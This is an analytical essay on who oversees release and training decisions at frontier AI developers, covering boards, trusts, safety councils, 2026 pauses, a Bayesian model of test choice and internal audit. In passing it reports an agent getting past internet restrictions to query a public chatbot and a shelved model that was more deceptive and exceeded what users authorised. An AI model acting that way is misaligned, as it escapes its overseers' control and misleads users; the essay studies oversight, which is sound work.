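The trust has used its power to appoint board members. In a statement published by Anthropic, Shah credited two departing trustees with work that included appointing Kreps and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. These appointments are evidence that the trust can shape the board, but they don't show that it has ever affected a decision about a model.

The trust also cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. Except where marginal risk is important to the case, trustees who wanted to stop a release would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them. Those directors would then have to win a vote against the chief executive. This could easily take longer than the release.

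The trustees may have more influence earlier on. Anthropic must regularly brief them on training, tests, safeguards and risk analyses, and the trust advises the company's leadership on major decisions. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, according to Anthropic's change log (Anthropic, 2026). But Bernanke, Fontaine and Stubbs are experts in economics, security and physics, and may need a lot of help to judge a disputed test of a model's behaviour. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi says the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

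Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee too. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) lists the committee's members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. According to loops, the trust fills both of their seats. The Responsible Scaling Policy of July 2026 refers only to the full board, so it gives this committee no separate power over a Risk Report.

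### Who can change the trust

The trust's independence also depends on who can abolish it. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by lawyers who worked on the arrangement, explains that a large enough majority of stockholders can amend the trust without the trustees' consent. The lawyers present this as a failsafe for stockholders in case the trustees act badly. They say the required majority grows over time because commitment matters more as the technology becomes more powerful.

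There is a reasonable case for such a failsafe, because the trustees choose their own successors and nobody outside the trust could otherwise correct a group that had become incompetent or eccentric. But stockholders could also use it against trustees who were doing their job well. Holding back a valuable model would cost stockholders money, and the trustees would have to make that decision knowing that stockholders could remove the trust's powers. Fortune (2026) calls the provision a "kill switch" in its report on a paper that nevertheless rates Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's.

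The exact majority is hard to establish. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found two sets of conditions in an earlier charter. One required 85% of the general voting power, excluding the trust's own stock. The other combined votes by separate groups of investors, including 75% of most of the voting preferred stock. AI Lab Watch could not tell whether the provision Anthropic had described publicly was this one or one in the trust agreement, which the company had not published.

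loops found no way for shareholders to override the trust in the charter as amended in September 2026. Under that version, converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares requires the trust's consent. loops concludes that any power to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, and notes that a separate voting agreement, also unpublished in October, might restrict the trust's choice of directors. An outsider could therefore know how many directors the trust elected without knowing how secure that power was.

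After the public share sale, Anthropic's seven co-founders will control 50.1% of the voting power on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Another class of stock will give other employees votes on a few matters. Zvi reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the threat to the trustees will shift from outside investors toward the people who build and sell the models. Employees may be more willing than investors to give up revenue for safety, but they also own shares in the company.

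These arrangements were close to taking effect in November 2026. Anthropic launched its roadshow, a series of presentations to possible investors, on November 10, according to its *Announcements* page.

### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is closer than Anthropic's policy to the procedure that Buhl and colleagues proposed. The September 2025 version defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless it has suitable safeguards. When a model reaches a level related to misuse, staff develop safeguards and write a safety case. Google DeepMind makes the model generally available only after a corporate governance body has found the safety case adequate. The September 2025 version also extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

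The framework gives three examples of such a body:

- **The Responsibility and Safety Council.** Google DeepMind has named its chairs as Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a vice-president responsible for the company's work on responsibility.
- **The AGI Safety Council.** Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, leads this group. It concentrates on extreme risks from very capable AI, and periodically reviews how the company applies the framework.
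- **The Trust and Compliance Council.** This is a council of Google as a whole, so it is at least outside the laboratory that built the model.

A council with this power is a stronger check than a board that Anthropic's executives notify afterwards, because the developer can't deploy the model until the council decides. The council also has members who understand the evidence, such as Legg, who can question the details of a safety case in a way few company directors could.

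However, the councils are much less independent than a board, because Ibrahim, King and Legg are senior figures in the organisation that wants to release the model. Buhl and colleagues keep the internal review separate from the leaders' decision, but Google DeepMind partly merges the two by putting leaders in charge of the reviewing councils.

The board of Alphabet, the parent company of Google and Google DeepMind, is responsible for the whole group. The framework gives the board no part in approving safety cases and does not require a council to refer difficult ones to it. The directors could still question management or order it to delay a release, as any board could. But they would first need to learn of a disputed decision, and they must also attend to Alphabet's search, advertising and cloud computing businesses.

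### Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Naver

The other large developers have written less about who decides. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025), research and product teams assess the residual risk, with help from other reviewers if necessary. A "leadership team" then asks for more information, requires further safeguards or approves the model. Meta does not name the members of this team or describe a board vote.

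Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from February 2025, staff who recommend deploying a model must argue in writing that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. The framework says that Microsoft's usual corporate procedures also apply, including internal audit and board oversight. The board therefore oversees the approval process, but the framework does not give it a decision about any particular model.

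xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 focused on test results. For example, xAI would deploy a model only if it lied less than half the time on an honesty benchmark. A numerical limit leaves executives less room to justify a release than a phrase such as "sufficiently minimize", but someone still has to choose the test, set the limit and decide what to do when the test misses a danger. xAI planned to appoint "risk owners" for particular risks but did not name a body that would approve their work.

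Under Naver's 2024 *AI Safety Framework*, the company's Future AI Center brings together different teams to discuss the risks of an AI system. A risk management working group then decides which issues to raise with the board. The board, or its risk management committee, makes the final decision.

This is the clearest case of a board with the deciding role. The directors have the formal authority that Anthropic's board has only when a case depends heavily on marginal risk, and that OpenAI's board has only if it intervenes. The working group still has considerable real authority, because the board can reject only what the group sends it. If the group wrongly treats a dangerous model as routine, the directors may never hear of it. The arrangement would be stronger if cases involving certain capabilities or test results went to the board automatically.

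The table compares the developers' written procedures. The dates are those of the main documents, and some companies may have revised theirs since.

| Developer | Author of the case | Executive decider | Approving body | Grade of approval | Published evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | Staff, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designate | Safety and Security Committee; full board | Veto and later review | The committee reviewed o1 in 2024 |
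| Anthropic (July 2026) | Internal experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Informed; both decide if marginal risk plays a major role | Risk Reports and appointments of directors; no known vote on a report |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Staff | Leaders on the councils | Internal councils | Deciding | No known account of a council's decision |
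| Meta (February 2025) | Research and product teams | Leadership team | None outside management | None | None known |
| xAI (August 2025) | Not specified | Not specified | None named | None | None known |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Staff | Executive officers for AI governance or their delegates | Board | General oversight only | None known |
| Naver (2024) | Future AI Center and working group | None named | Board or risk management committee | Deciding | None known |

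### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI published a comparison of 12 developers' frameworks. They turned practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance into 65 weighted criteria, then gave each company a percentage score on each criterion, making 780 scores in all. Each score comes with quotations from the framework, the reasons for it and a suggested improvement, and readers can check it against the documents.

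Overall scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. The gap between this hypothetical company and the median was largest in governance, at 75% versus 20%. Methods for measuring AI risk are still new, but companies in other industries have long known how to set up audits and risk committees, so it is harder to blame low governance scores on immature technology.

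For board oversight, OpenAI and Naver each scored 90%, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine companies scored 10% or less. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, compared with a median of zero. Both scores fit Anthropic's procedure, in which the Responsible Scaling Officer has a detailed job description and the board mostly hears about decisions others have made.

The equal scores for OpenAI and Naver also show a weakness in the method, since one company's board makes the final decision and the other's can only intervene. A high score shows that a company has described a role for its board, but readers have to check the text to learn whether the board's approval is required.

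Stelling and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They graded documents, so a company could score well even if its committee never challenges anyone, or badly because it does not describe its directors' careful work. They focused more on whether commitments existed than on how good they were, and the scoring involved subjective judgement. Their criteria also come from a risk management framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, co-wrote the comparison. A company with a sound but unusual arrangement might lose marks for departing from that framework.

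Anthropic's score of 25% is also out of date, because it predates the February 2026 rewrite. It does not reflect the joint vote on marginal risk or the trust's new power to request outside reviews. Those changes might raise its score for board oversight, although its executives still approve an ordinary Risk Report before the board receives it. OpenAI's 90% may soon be out of date too, because the company is rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

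## Who decided the releases, pauses and cancellations of 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each held back a model or stopped some training for safety reasons in 2026. Every named person who publicly explained one of these decisions was an executive. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) comes closest to an exception, because some reporters credited it with the final say over the release of GPT-6 Astra, though they did not describe a vote. No company announcement or news report on these decisions describes a board overruling management.

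### OpenAI's pause in August

On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its testing, paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, and slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

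OpenAI disclosed larger steps on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Right after the Hugging Face break-in in July, it had also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the affected jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. Many jobs involving Astra were still waiting in August, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new, more secure systems first.

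The post is signed only "OpenAI" and does not mention the SSC or the board. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency" at a press briefing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research, on the company's new requirements for safe development. Their explanations of the decision don't establish that either of them made it.

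When OpenAI's executives paused training for two weeks, they were partly applying a rule the company had adopted before it knew which model would trigger it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns, and adds that the Preparedness Framework committed the company to pausing once a model reached Critical. The framework itself requires OpenAI to stop only if it lacks sufficient safeguards. The rule does not fully explain the decision, because the pause covered several models and OpenAI had found evidence of Critical capability in only one.

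OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for the delays. It restarted the large training run on 28 August.

The company also gave staff below the top executives a way to stop work. When its monitoring system raises a highest-priority alert, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The August post does not explain who may then approve a restart. For board oversight, the restart is a more important decision than the pause. A pause reduces the risk, and few directors would want to overrule one on safety grounds. Restarting a frontier run takes the risk on again, so it is much more like a release, the kind of proposal that Fama and Jensen would want a separate group to ratify.

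### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Two days later the company began releasing it, at first to a limited group of customers.

This decision tests the committee's powers better than any other in 2026. OpenAI had never rated a model Critical before, and management wanted to go ahead. Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*, an Argentine report that draws on TechCrunch, describes the SSC as having the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models, and gives Astra as an example.

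That describes a power the committee holds. It would be accurate whether the committee had voted for Astra, had read the evidence and raised no objection, or had only learned that the release was coming. Because the committee has only a veto, a release needs no action from it. The reporters did not establish that the committee examined Astra and cleared it.

Some evidence suggests the committee was involved. The full board joined the committee's review of o1 in 2024, and OpenAI promised the committee regular reports on the technical assessments of later models and on monitoring after release. If OpenAI kept that promise, the members received an assessment of Astra. The release came almost four weeks after the first public warning, so they also had time to study one. But it came only two days after the public announcement of the Critical rating, and it isn't publicly known when the members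 received the evidence or whether they asked for any changes.

Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, had not commented publicly on OpenAI's recent safety incidents by the second week of September, and OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked for his view. Directors usually keep board discussions confidential, so his silence may mean very little. But OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general rely on his oversight, so the public has a stronger interest in his actions than in those of an ordinary director.

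Paul Christiano, who helped invent training AI models on human feedback, became the committee's fifth member just after the release. He joined the OpenAI Foundation's board on 9 September, so he had no part in the decision on Astra as a director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also asked outsiders to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can verify that OpenAI released Astra and can test its safeguards, but they have no similar way to check the committee's work.

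### A second pause and a shelved model

OpenAI paused training again in late September after an agent got past its internet restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. The pause applied to the company's most capable models and also covered evaluations and other work in which those models used tools.

By the end of November, OpenAI was citing this pause as evidence that it would accept a competitive disadvantage for the sake of safety. It had paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to the Greek site Infocom, which relays a TechCrunch report. TechCrunch had asked whether the pause was still in force, but Infocom reports no answer, so its readers could not tell whether training had resumed or who had approved any resumption.

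The best-documented decision is OpenAI's choice not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the models in the September pause. OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September. Its annual developers' conference was the next day (Israel National News, *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*).

Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said OpenAI held the model back because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what a user had authorised and for telling the user what it had done, in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain also described a trade-off, in which a model that keeps strictly within its instructions may give up too easily when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting.

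Jain also told *The Wall Street Journal*, in an interview quoted by thezvi, that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and sometimes turned to outside tools even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI's researchers had raised these concerns during internal testing. On CNBC, Sam Altman described the decision as normal business, saying the model would not have been good for users.

As far as is publicly known, then, the issue went from researchers to the head of safety systems to the chief executive. This fits the written rules, which would not have required the SSC to do anything. The Preparedness Framework may not have required OpenAI to hold the model back, because its thresholds are based on what a model is capable of, while Jain's complaints were about how this one behaved. Altman's remark suggests that executives may have treated the matter as an ordinary decision about product quality.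 If so, the case shows that the staff's judgement was good, but it barely tested the formal safeguards.

Shelving the model probably hurt OpenAI less than the headlines suggested. The company hoped to train the same base model further and use it in later GPT-6 models. It had added two other models to the GPT-6 line the week before, and GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old. thezvi thought OpenAI could skip this version without much harm, although he thought the decision left Anthropic in a strong position.

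### Anthropic's delays and Meta's

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview after warning that attackers could exploit its skill at finding software flaws. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave the public explanation. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches commentary critical of the company, reports that he wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". His account is unusually specific about what Anthropic lost by being cautious, but he also gets the credit for that caution.

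Mythos 5 is a rare case in which someone outside management demonstrably changed an outcome. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June, days after releasing them, to comply with a directive from President Trump. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that OpenAI then restricted its GPT-5.6 Sol model at the administration's request. In both cases the pressure came from the government, not a board.

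Over the summer, Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations and stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it disclosed on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

On 30 November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, the company's longest announced training delay. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and that Amodei denied an incident had prompted the delay. Amodei considered the six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

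Amodei announced several smaller restrictions at the same time. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic had postponed the general release of some advanced models that did not meet its standards, and limited internal use of another while it ran more tests. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help develop a more powerful one. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei promised to extend the pretraining delay if he and his colleagues were not satisfied with their progress by January.

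Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check any of this. The company chose both the original date and the new one, and it will decide when the safety work is good enough. It also kept selling new models, including two announced on 9 November. Anthropic's share price rose by about 7% on the day the delay made headlines, although Tech Trenches acknowledges that index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason.

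The objection is strong on who controls the pause but weaker on whether it happened. Anthropic had already disclosed a pretraining delay of more than a month in its October share registration, where a false statement would carry legal risk. US law requires a majority of a company's directors to sign such a document, so Anthropic's board had good reason to know about the delay before the public announcement. This does not show that the board decided on the delay or could have refused it.

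Amodei has claimed more generally that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that the company sometimes does this, but says that at other times it does not, and that sometimes circumstances force its decision.

Meta's case is the hardest to assess because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also chairs the board and controls a majority of the shareholder votes. In September he said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, and suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Even if the board had formally approved the delay, it would be difficult to separate its decision from his.

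### The decisions compared

The third column lists those who explained each decision publicly. They may not have been the people who made it.

| Developer | Decision in 2026 | Who explained it | Reported role of the board or its committee | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two-week pause in reinforcement learning, announced 18 August | Pachocki and Glaese | None | "Great cost and delays" from the wider security work |
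| OpenAI | Largest training run on hold until 28 August | Pachocki and Glaese | None | Delay, with no estimate of its value |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September | The company | Press reports of a final say, but no reported vote | Slower development and stronger safeguards |
| OpenAI | Pause in training and tool use, late September | The company | None | A competitive cost, with no figure |
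| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, 28 September | Jain and Altman | None | One release, with the base model kept for later use |
| Anthropic | Restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview | Amodei | None | Much of a lead of several months, on Amodei's estimate |
| Anthropic | Summer pauses in evaluations and training | The company | None | Several weeks of the affected work |
| Anthropic | Pretraining delayed from November to January | Amodei | None, though a majority of directors had to sign the October filing | At least six weeks |
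| Meta | Muse model delayed | Zuckerberg | None | Unknown |

Executives at these companies did sometimes resist commercial pressure and refuse to go ahead, even at some loss to their companies. OpenAI, for example, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on the eve of a developers' conference. The written rules also had some effect, at least in August, when OpenAI slowed work on Astra as its framework required.

But eight of the nine decisions were to stop, delay or restrict something, and executives could make those without a board. Directors are most useful when management wants to proceed and the evidence is doubtful. Only the release of GPT-6 Astra fits this description among the decisions in the table, and the public knows almost nothing about what the directors did. Restarting OpenAI's largest training run would also fit. Pauses can show that executives were careful, but they don't show whether anyone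 could have stopped them if they hadn't been.

### Refusals that nobody published

The SSC's review of o1 in 2024 is the clearest published instance of the committee examining a particular model, and OpenAI did not report that the review changed anything. No published minutes, testimony, interview or system card (the safety document a developer publishes with a model) is known to show that a board or board committee changed the outcome of any 2026 decision. This conclusion rests on a narrow set of news reports and company posts, and a sentence in a long system card or hearing transcript could overturn it.

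Even a complete search of published documents would show only that nobody had published a refusal. Suppose Kolter's committee had told OpenAI in August that the evidence on Astra was too thin and asked for two more weeks of tests. OpenAI could have done the tests and announced the delay as its own decision, and outsiders would have seen much the same events. The committee could also have asked for tighter limits on who received the model. A good working relationship between directors and executives might produce many changes like these without a formal refusal.

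OpenAI would have had some incentive to publicise a refusal. It spent the autumn presenting its pauses as proof of restraint, and showing that the SSC had delayed a model would have helped persuade two attorneys general that the oversight they had negotiated was working. But it would also have revealed that executives had proposed a release their own directors considered unsafe, so company lawyers would probably have advised against publishing it. The absence of a published refusal is therefore weak evidence that the committee never refused anything.

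OpenAI could answer most of the question without disclosing anything sensitive about a model. For each major release, it could publish the date the committee received the safety evidence, whether members asked for more work or a narrower release, and whether the company complied before launch.

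## What the board is told and who checks it

Even directors who receive a safety case in good time depend on the people who wrote it. Staff choose most of the tests, run them and report the results, and they work for executives who usually want to go ahead. Someone could hide a bad result. Even if staff report every result truthfully, the board can still approve a dangerous model because they didn't test for the danger or didn't look hard enough.

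### Why the choice of test matters

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) work out how far someone can sway a rational decision-maker just by choosing what she learns. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses the investigation, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but he must by law report everything he finds. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. After a complete investigation, she would convict 30% of defendants. The investigation that works best for the prosecutor leads her to convict 60%, even though she knows why he designed it that way.

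The same reasoning applies to a board. Suppose 80% of the models executives propose to release are safe, and the board approves a model only when it is at least 95% confident that the model is safe. Without a test, the board is 80% confident that each model is safe, so it rejects them all. The executives want every model approved, and they choose the test.

Their best test passes every safe model, since failing one would lose an approval and gain nothing. It also passes some unsafe models, but only so many that the board can still be 95% confident in a model that passes. Let q be the share of unsafe models that pass. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the board's confidence after a pass:

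0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.20 × q) = 0.95

Solving this gives q = 0.21, so 21% of the unsafe models pass the test. The share of all models that pass is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.21 = 0.84, which equals 0.80 ÷ 0.95.

No honest test could get more than about 84% of models approved. Some results raise the board's confidence and others lower it, but the average over all possible results has to stay at the initial 80%. If the board ended up at least 95% confident in a larger share of models, that average would exceed 80%.

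For 1,000 proposed models, the results are:

| Test | Safe models approved, out of 800 | Unsafe models approved, out of 200 | Share of all models approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Fully revealing test | 800 | 0 | 80% |
| Executives' best test | 800 | 42 | 84% |

The executives win approval only four percentage points more often than they would with a fully revealing test, but every extra approval is for an unsafe model. The approvals still meet the board's standard, because 95% of the approved models are safe.

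By its own values, the board nevertheless does no better under this arrangement than if it had refused every release. By requiring 95% confidence, it treats one unsafe release as 19 times as bad as one safe release is good, since 95 is 19 times 5. At that rate, 42 unsafe releases cancel the benefit of all 800 safe ones.

A stricter board is better protected. If four-fifths of proposed models are safe and the board requires 95% confidence, the executives' best test lets through 21% of unsafe models. Requiring 99% confidence would reduce that to 4%. A good safety record weakens the board's protection. If only half of proposed models were safe, the 95% standard would let through about 5% of the unsafe ones. Once the board believes that 95% of models are safe, it approves them without a test, so executives who care only about approval have no reason to run an informative one.

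These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The board and the executives start with the same estimate of 80%, and the executives have no private knowledge about the particular model.
- The executives choose the test before they see any results, and then report the result honestly.
- The board knows how the test works and updates its beliefs correctly.
- When the board is exactly 95% confident, it approves.
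- The executives can design a test with any error rate they like, and the board cannot order a different one.
- The executives care only about approval.

Real developers don't meet most of these assumptions. Nobody can tune a safety test to miss exactly 21% of unsafe models, and executives who shelve a model just before a conference care about more than approval. But staff decide how long outside attackers get, how good their tools are and which score counts as a warning, and each of these choices affects how many unsafe models would pass. Staff have also usually seen early results before they choose the final tests, so they may know which ones the model will do well on, and if they do, a board should trust a pass less.

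The two sides may also start with different beliefs, a case Alonso and Câmara analyse in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*. They observe that people in organisations often influence those in charge by controlling what they can learn from an experiment.

Directors can't redo the tests, but they can ask how often an unsafe model would pass them. Anthropic used to require its board to approve evaluations in advance, which gave directors a chance to ask this before anyone had results to defend.

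### What OpenAI's directors learned in 2022 and 2023

In the model, the board knows which test took place. But in 2022 and 2023, OpenAI's directors sometimes didn't know whether the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had done a required review. The DSB was the joint body with Microsoft that had to approve releases of the most capable models.

In the winter of 2022, OpenAI's directors discussed three contentious additions to GPT-4. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Sam Altman, reports that he told them the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had approved all three. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the documents and found that the DSB had approved only one.

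At about the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India, before the DSB had reviewed it. According to Hagey, the independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had mentioned the test during the meeting. When *The New York Times* reported the test in June 2024, Microsoft denied that it had used GPT-4. It later confirmed the test and said that the DSB had approved it afterwards.

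The episode came up again in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI's AGI readiness team in 2021 and left in 2024 after the company disbanded it, testified that Microsoft had deployed the model before the DSB evaluated it (Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches*, 2026). She did not think this version of GPT-4 was very dangerous. But she thought OpenAI needed to set strong precedents while the stakes were low, so that people would follow the process reliably when models became more powerful, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

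In November 2023, OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4. Hagey writes that Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's legal department had said the model did not need to go to the DSB. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who denied saying this.

The independent directors learned of this exchange in the autumn of 2023 from a 52-page memo about Altman, sent by Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a fellow director. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said that most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. So the board received even its best-documented evidence second-hand, through an executive who had decided to bypass the chief executive.

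The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the best-known case. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that nobody told the board in advance and that directors learned of it on Twitter.

Altman could reasonably argue that ChatGPT was a routine release that a chief executive would not normally take to a board. OpenAI presented it as a modest research preview, built on a type of model that developers had already been using for months, and hardly anyone at the company expected it to become a huge product. Altman said in 2024 that he disagreed significantly with Toner's recollection of events. A law firm that OpenAI hired to examine his brief dismissal in November 2023 also concluded that the board had not removed him out of concern about product safety or the pace of development.

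The 2026 trial did not settle who was right. Musk had accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission, so the history of the DSB was only part of the background. Musk's lawyers also wanted to discredit Altman. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that they cited testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner when they cross-examined him, and that Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reports that former directors criticised Altman's honesty and integrity. OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, which Musk founded.

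The evidence is strongest for the India test, because Microsoft eventually confirmed it and Campbell's testimony supports it. The claims about the three features and GPT-4 Turbo rest more on the accounts of people who had fallen out with Altman. Even on a reading generous to Altman, the directors had no reliable way to learn what the DSB had decided. A rule requiring the DSB to send them its decisions directly would have made Toner's request for documents unnecessary, and would have given Altman a record to cite if he was right.

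Directors could not have learned from such a record how good the reviews were. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reports that Toner said in her deposition that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that the DSB's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. A director who knew that the DSB had approved a feature would still have had to ask how it reached that decision.

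### The letter from three dismissed researchers

Two of the disclosures from 2022 and 2023 depended on employees willing to talk to a director. Such people matter in any large organisation because warnings can fail to reach the top, as happened at NASA before the Challenger launch. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had been unusually willing to speak.

The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni were lead authors on an influential paper about monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Korbak was also OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. All three had recently voiced alarm in public. thezvi quotes a post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

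Besides making requests about monitoring and open discussion, the researchers' letter to the board and safety committees asked OpenAI to keep its public promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, and not to use the dismissals as a reason to back out. The researchers also wanted OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

The researchers believe that OpenAI dismissed them for advocating safety and that its stated reason, mishandling sensitive information, was a pretext. OpenAI denies this and says the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. A research leader told staff in a memo that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations.

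thezvi points out that OpenAI would have expressed support for such modest requests whether or not it meant it. He also accepts that there can be legal and ethical reasons for a company not to explain a dismissal in public.

Those reasons don't prevent OpenAI from explaining itself to its directors. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require information from management, so it could read the investigation file and speak to the three researchers without publishing anything. If the file supports OpenAI, the committee could say it had checked. If it doesn't, the directors would have learned that management had removed people who helped outsiders examine the company. Either way, they would know more than they could from the letter and the memo, which each give one side of the dispute.

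An open letter is a poor substitute for a regular channel. The three who wrote this one had already lost their jobs, so they could speak freely but no longer had access to new information. Employees who still have that access may keep quiet for fear of being dismissed too, even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing the three.

### Auditors who work for the board

Jonas Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, first circulated in 2023, proposes that these developers set up internal audit teams, as banks and other large companies already do. An internal audit team consists of employees who check whether the company's risk management works. They are independent of senior management and report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee.

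Schuett places this team in a standard scheme called the Three Lines Model. The first line is the staff who build and sell the product and manage its risks day to day. The second line is specialists who advise and challenge the first line, much as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) does. The third line is internal audit, which tells the board how well the other two are doing.

An internal auditor might have caught the India test simply by comparing the list of models in use with the list of DSB approvals, and could then have told the directors that an approval was missing. Schuett also suggests that internal audit could be a contact point for whistleblowers, which would give employees a way to raise concerns other than through a hallway conversation or the press.

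The team could also help choose the tests. For example, it could have engineers deliberately train some models to behave dangerously, mix them in with ordinary ones, and count how many of the dangerous ones the company's tests caught. That would give the board a rough estimate of q, the share of unsafe models that pass. If the engineers trained ten dangerous models, a test that misses 21% of unsafe models would still catch all ten about 9% of the time. Models made dangerous on purpose may also be easier to catch than those that become dangerous unintentionally.

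Internal audit offers better access and secrecy than any outside reviewer. Its staff already work under the company's confidentiality rules, so the board can receive their findings without redactions. The timing is less certain, because auditors usually examine a process at intervals and don't normally sign off on each decision. A board that wanted an audit before a major release would have to ask for one and be willing to wait.

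Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on whether the auditors can recognise bad practice. Finding such auditors is a serious problem for an AI developer, because the people best able to judge a test for deceptive behaviour are mostly the ones who design such tests, and few of them are likely to want to work as auditors.

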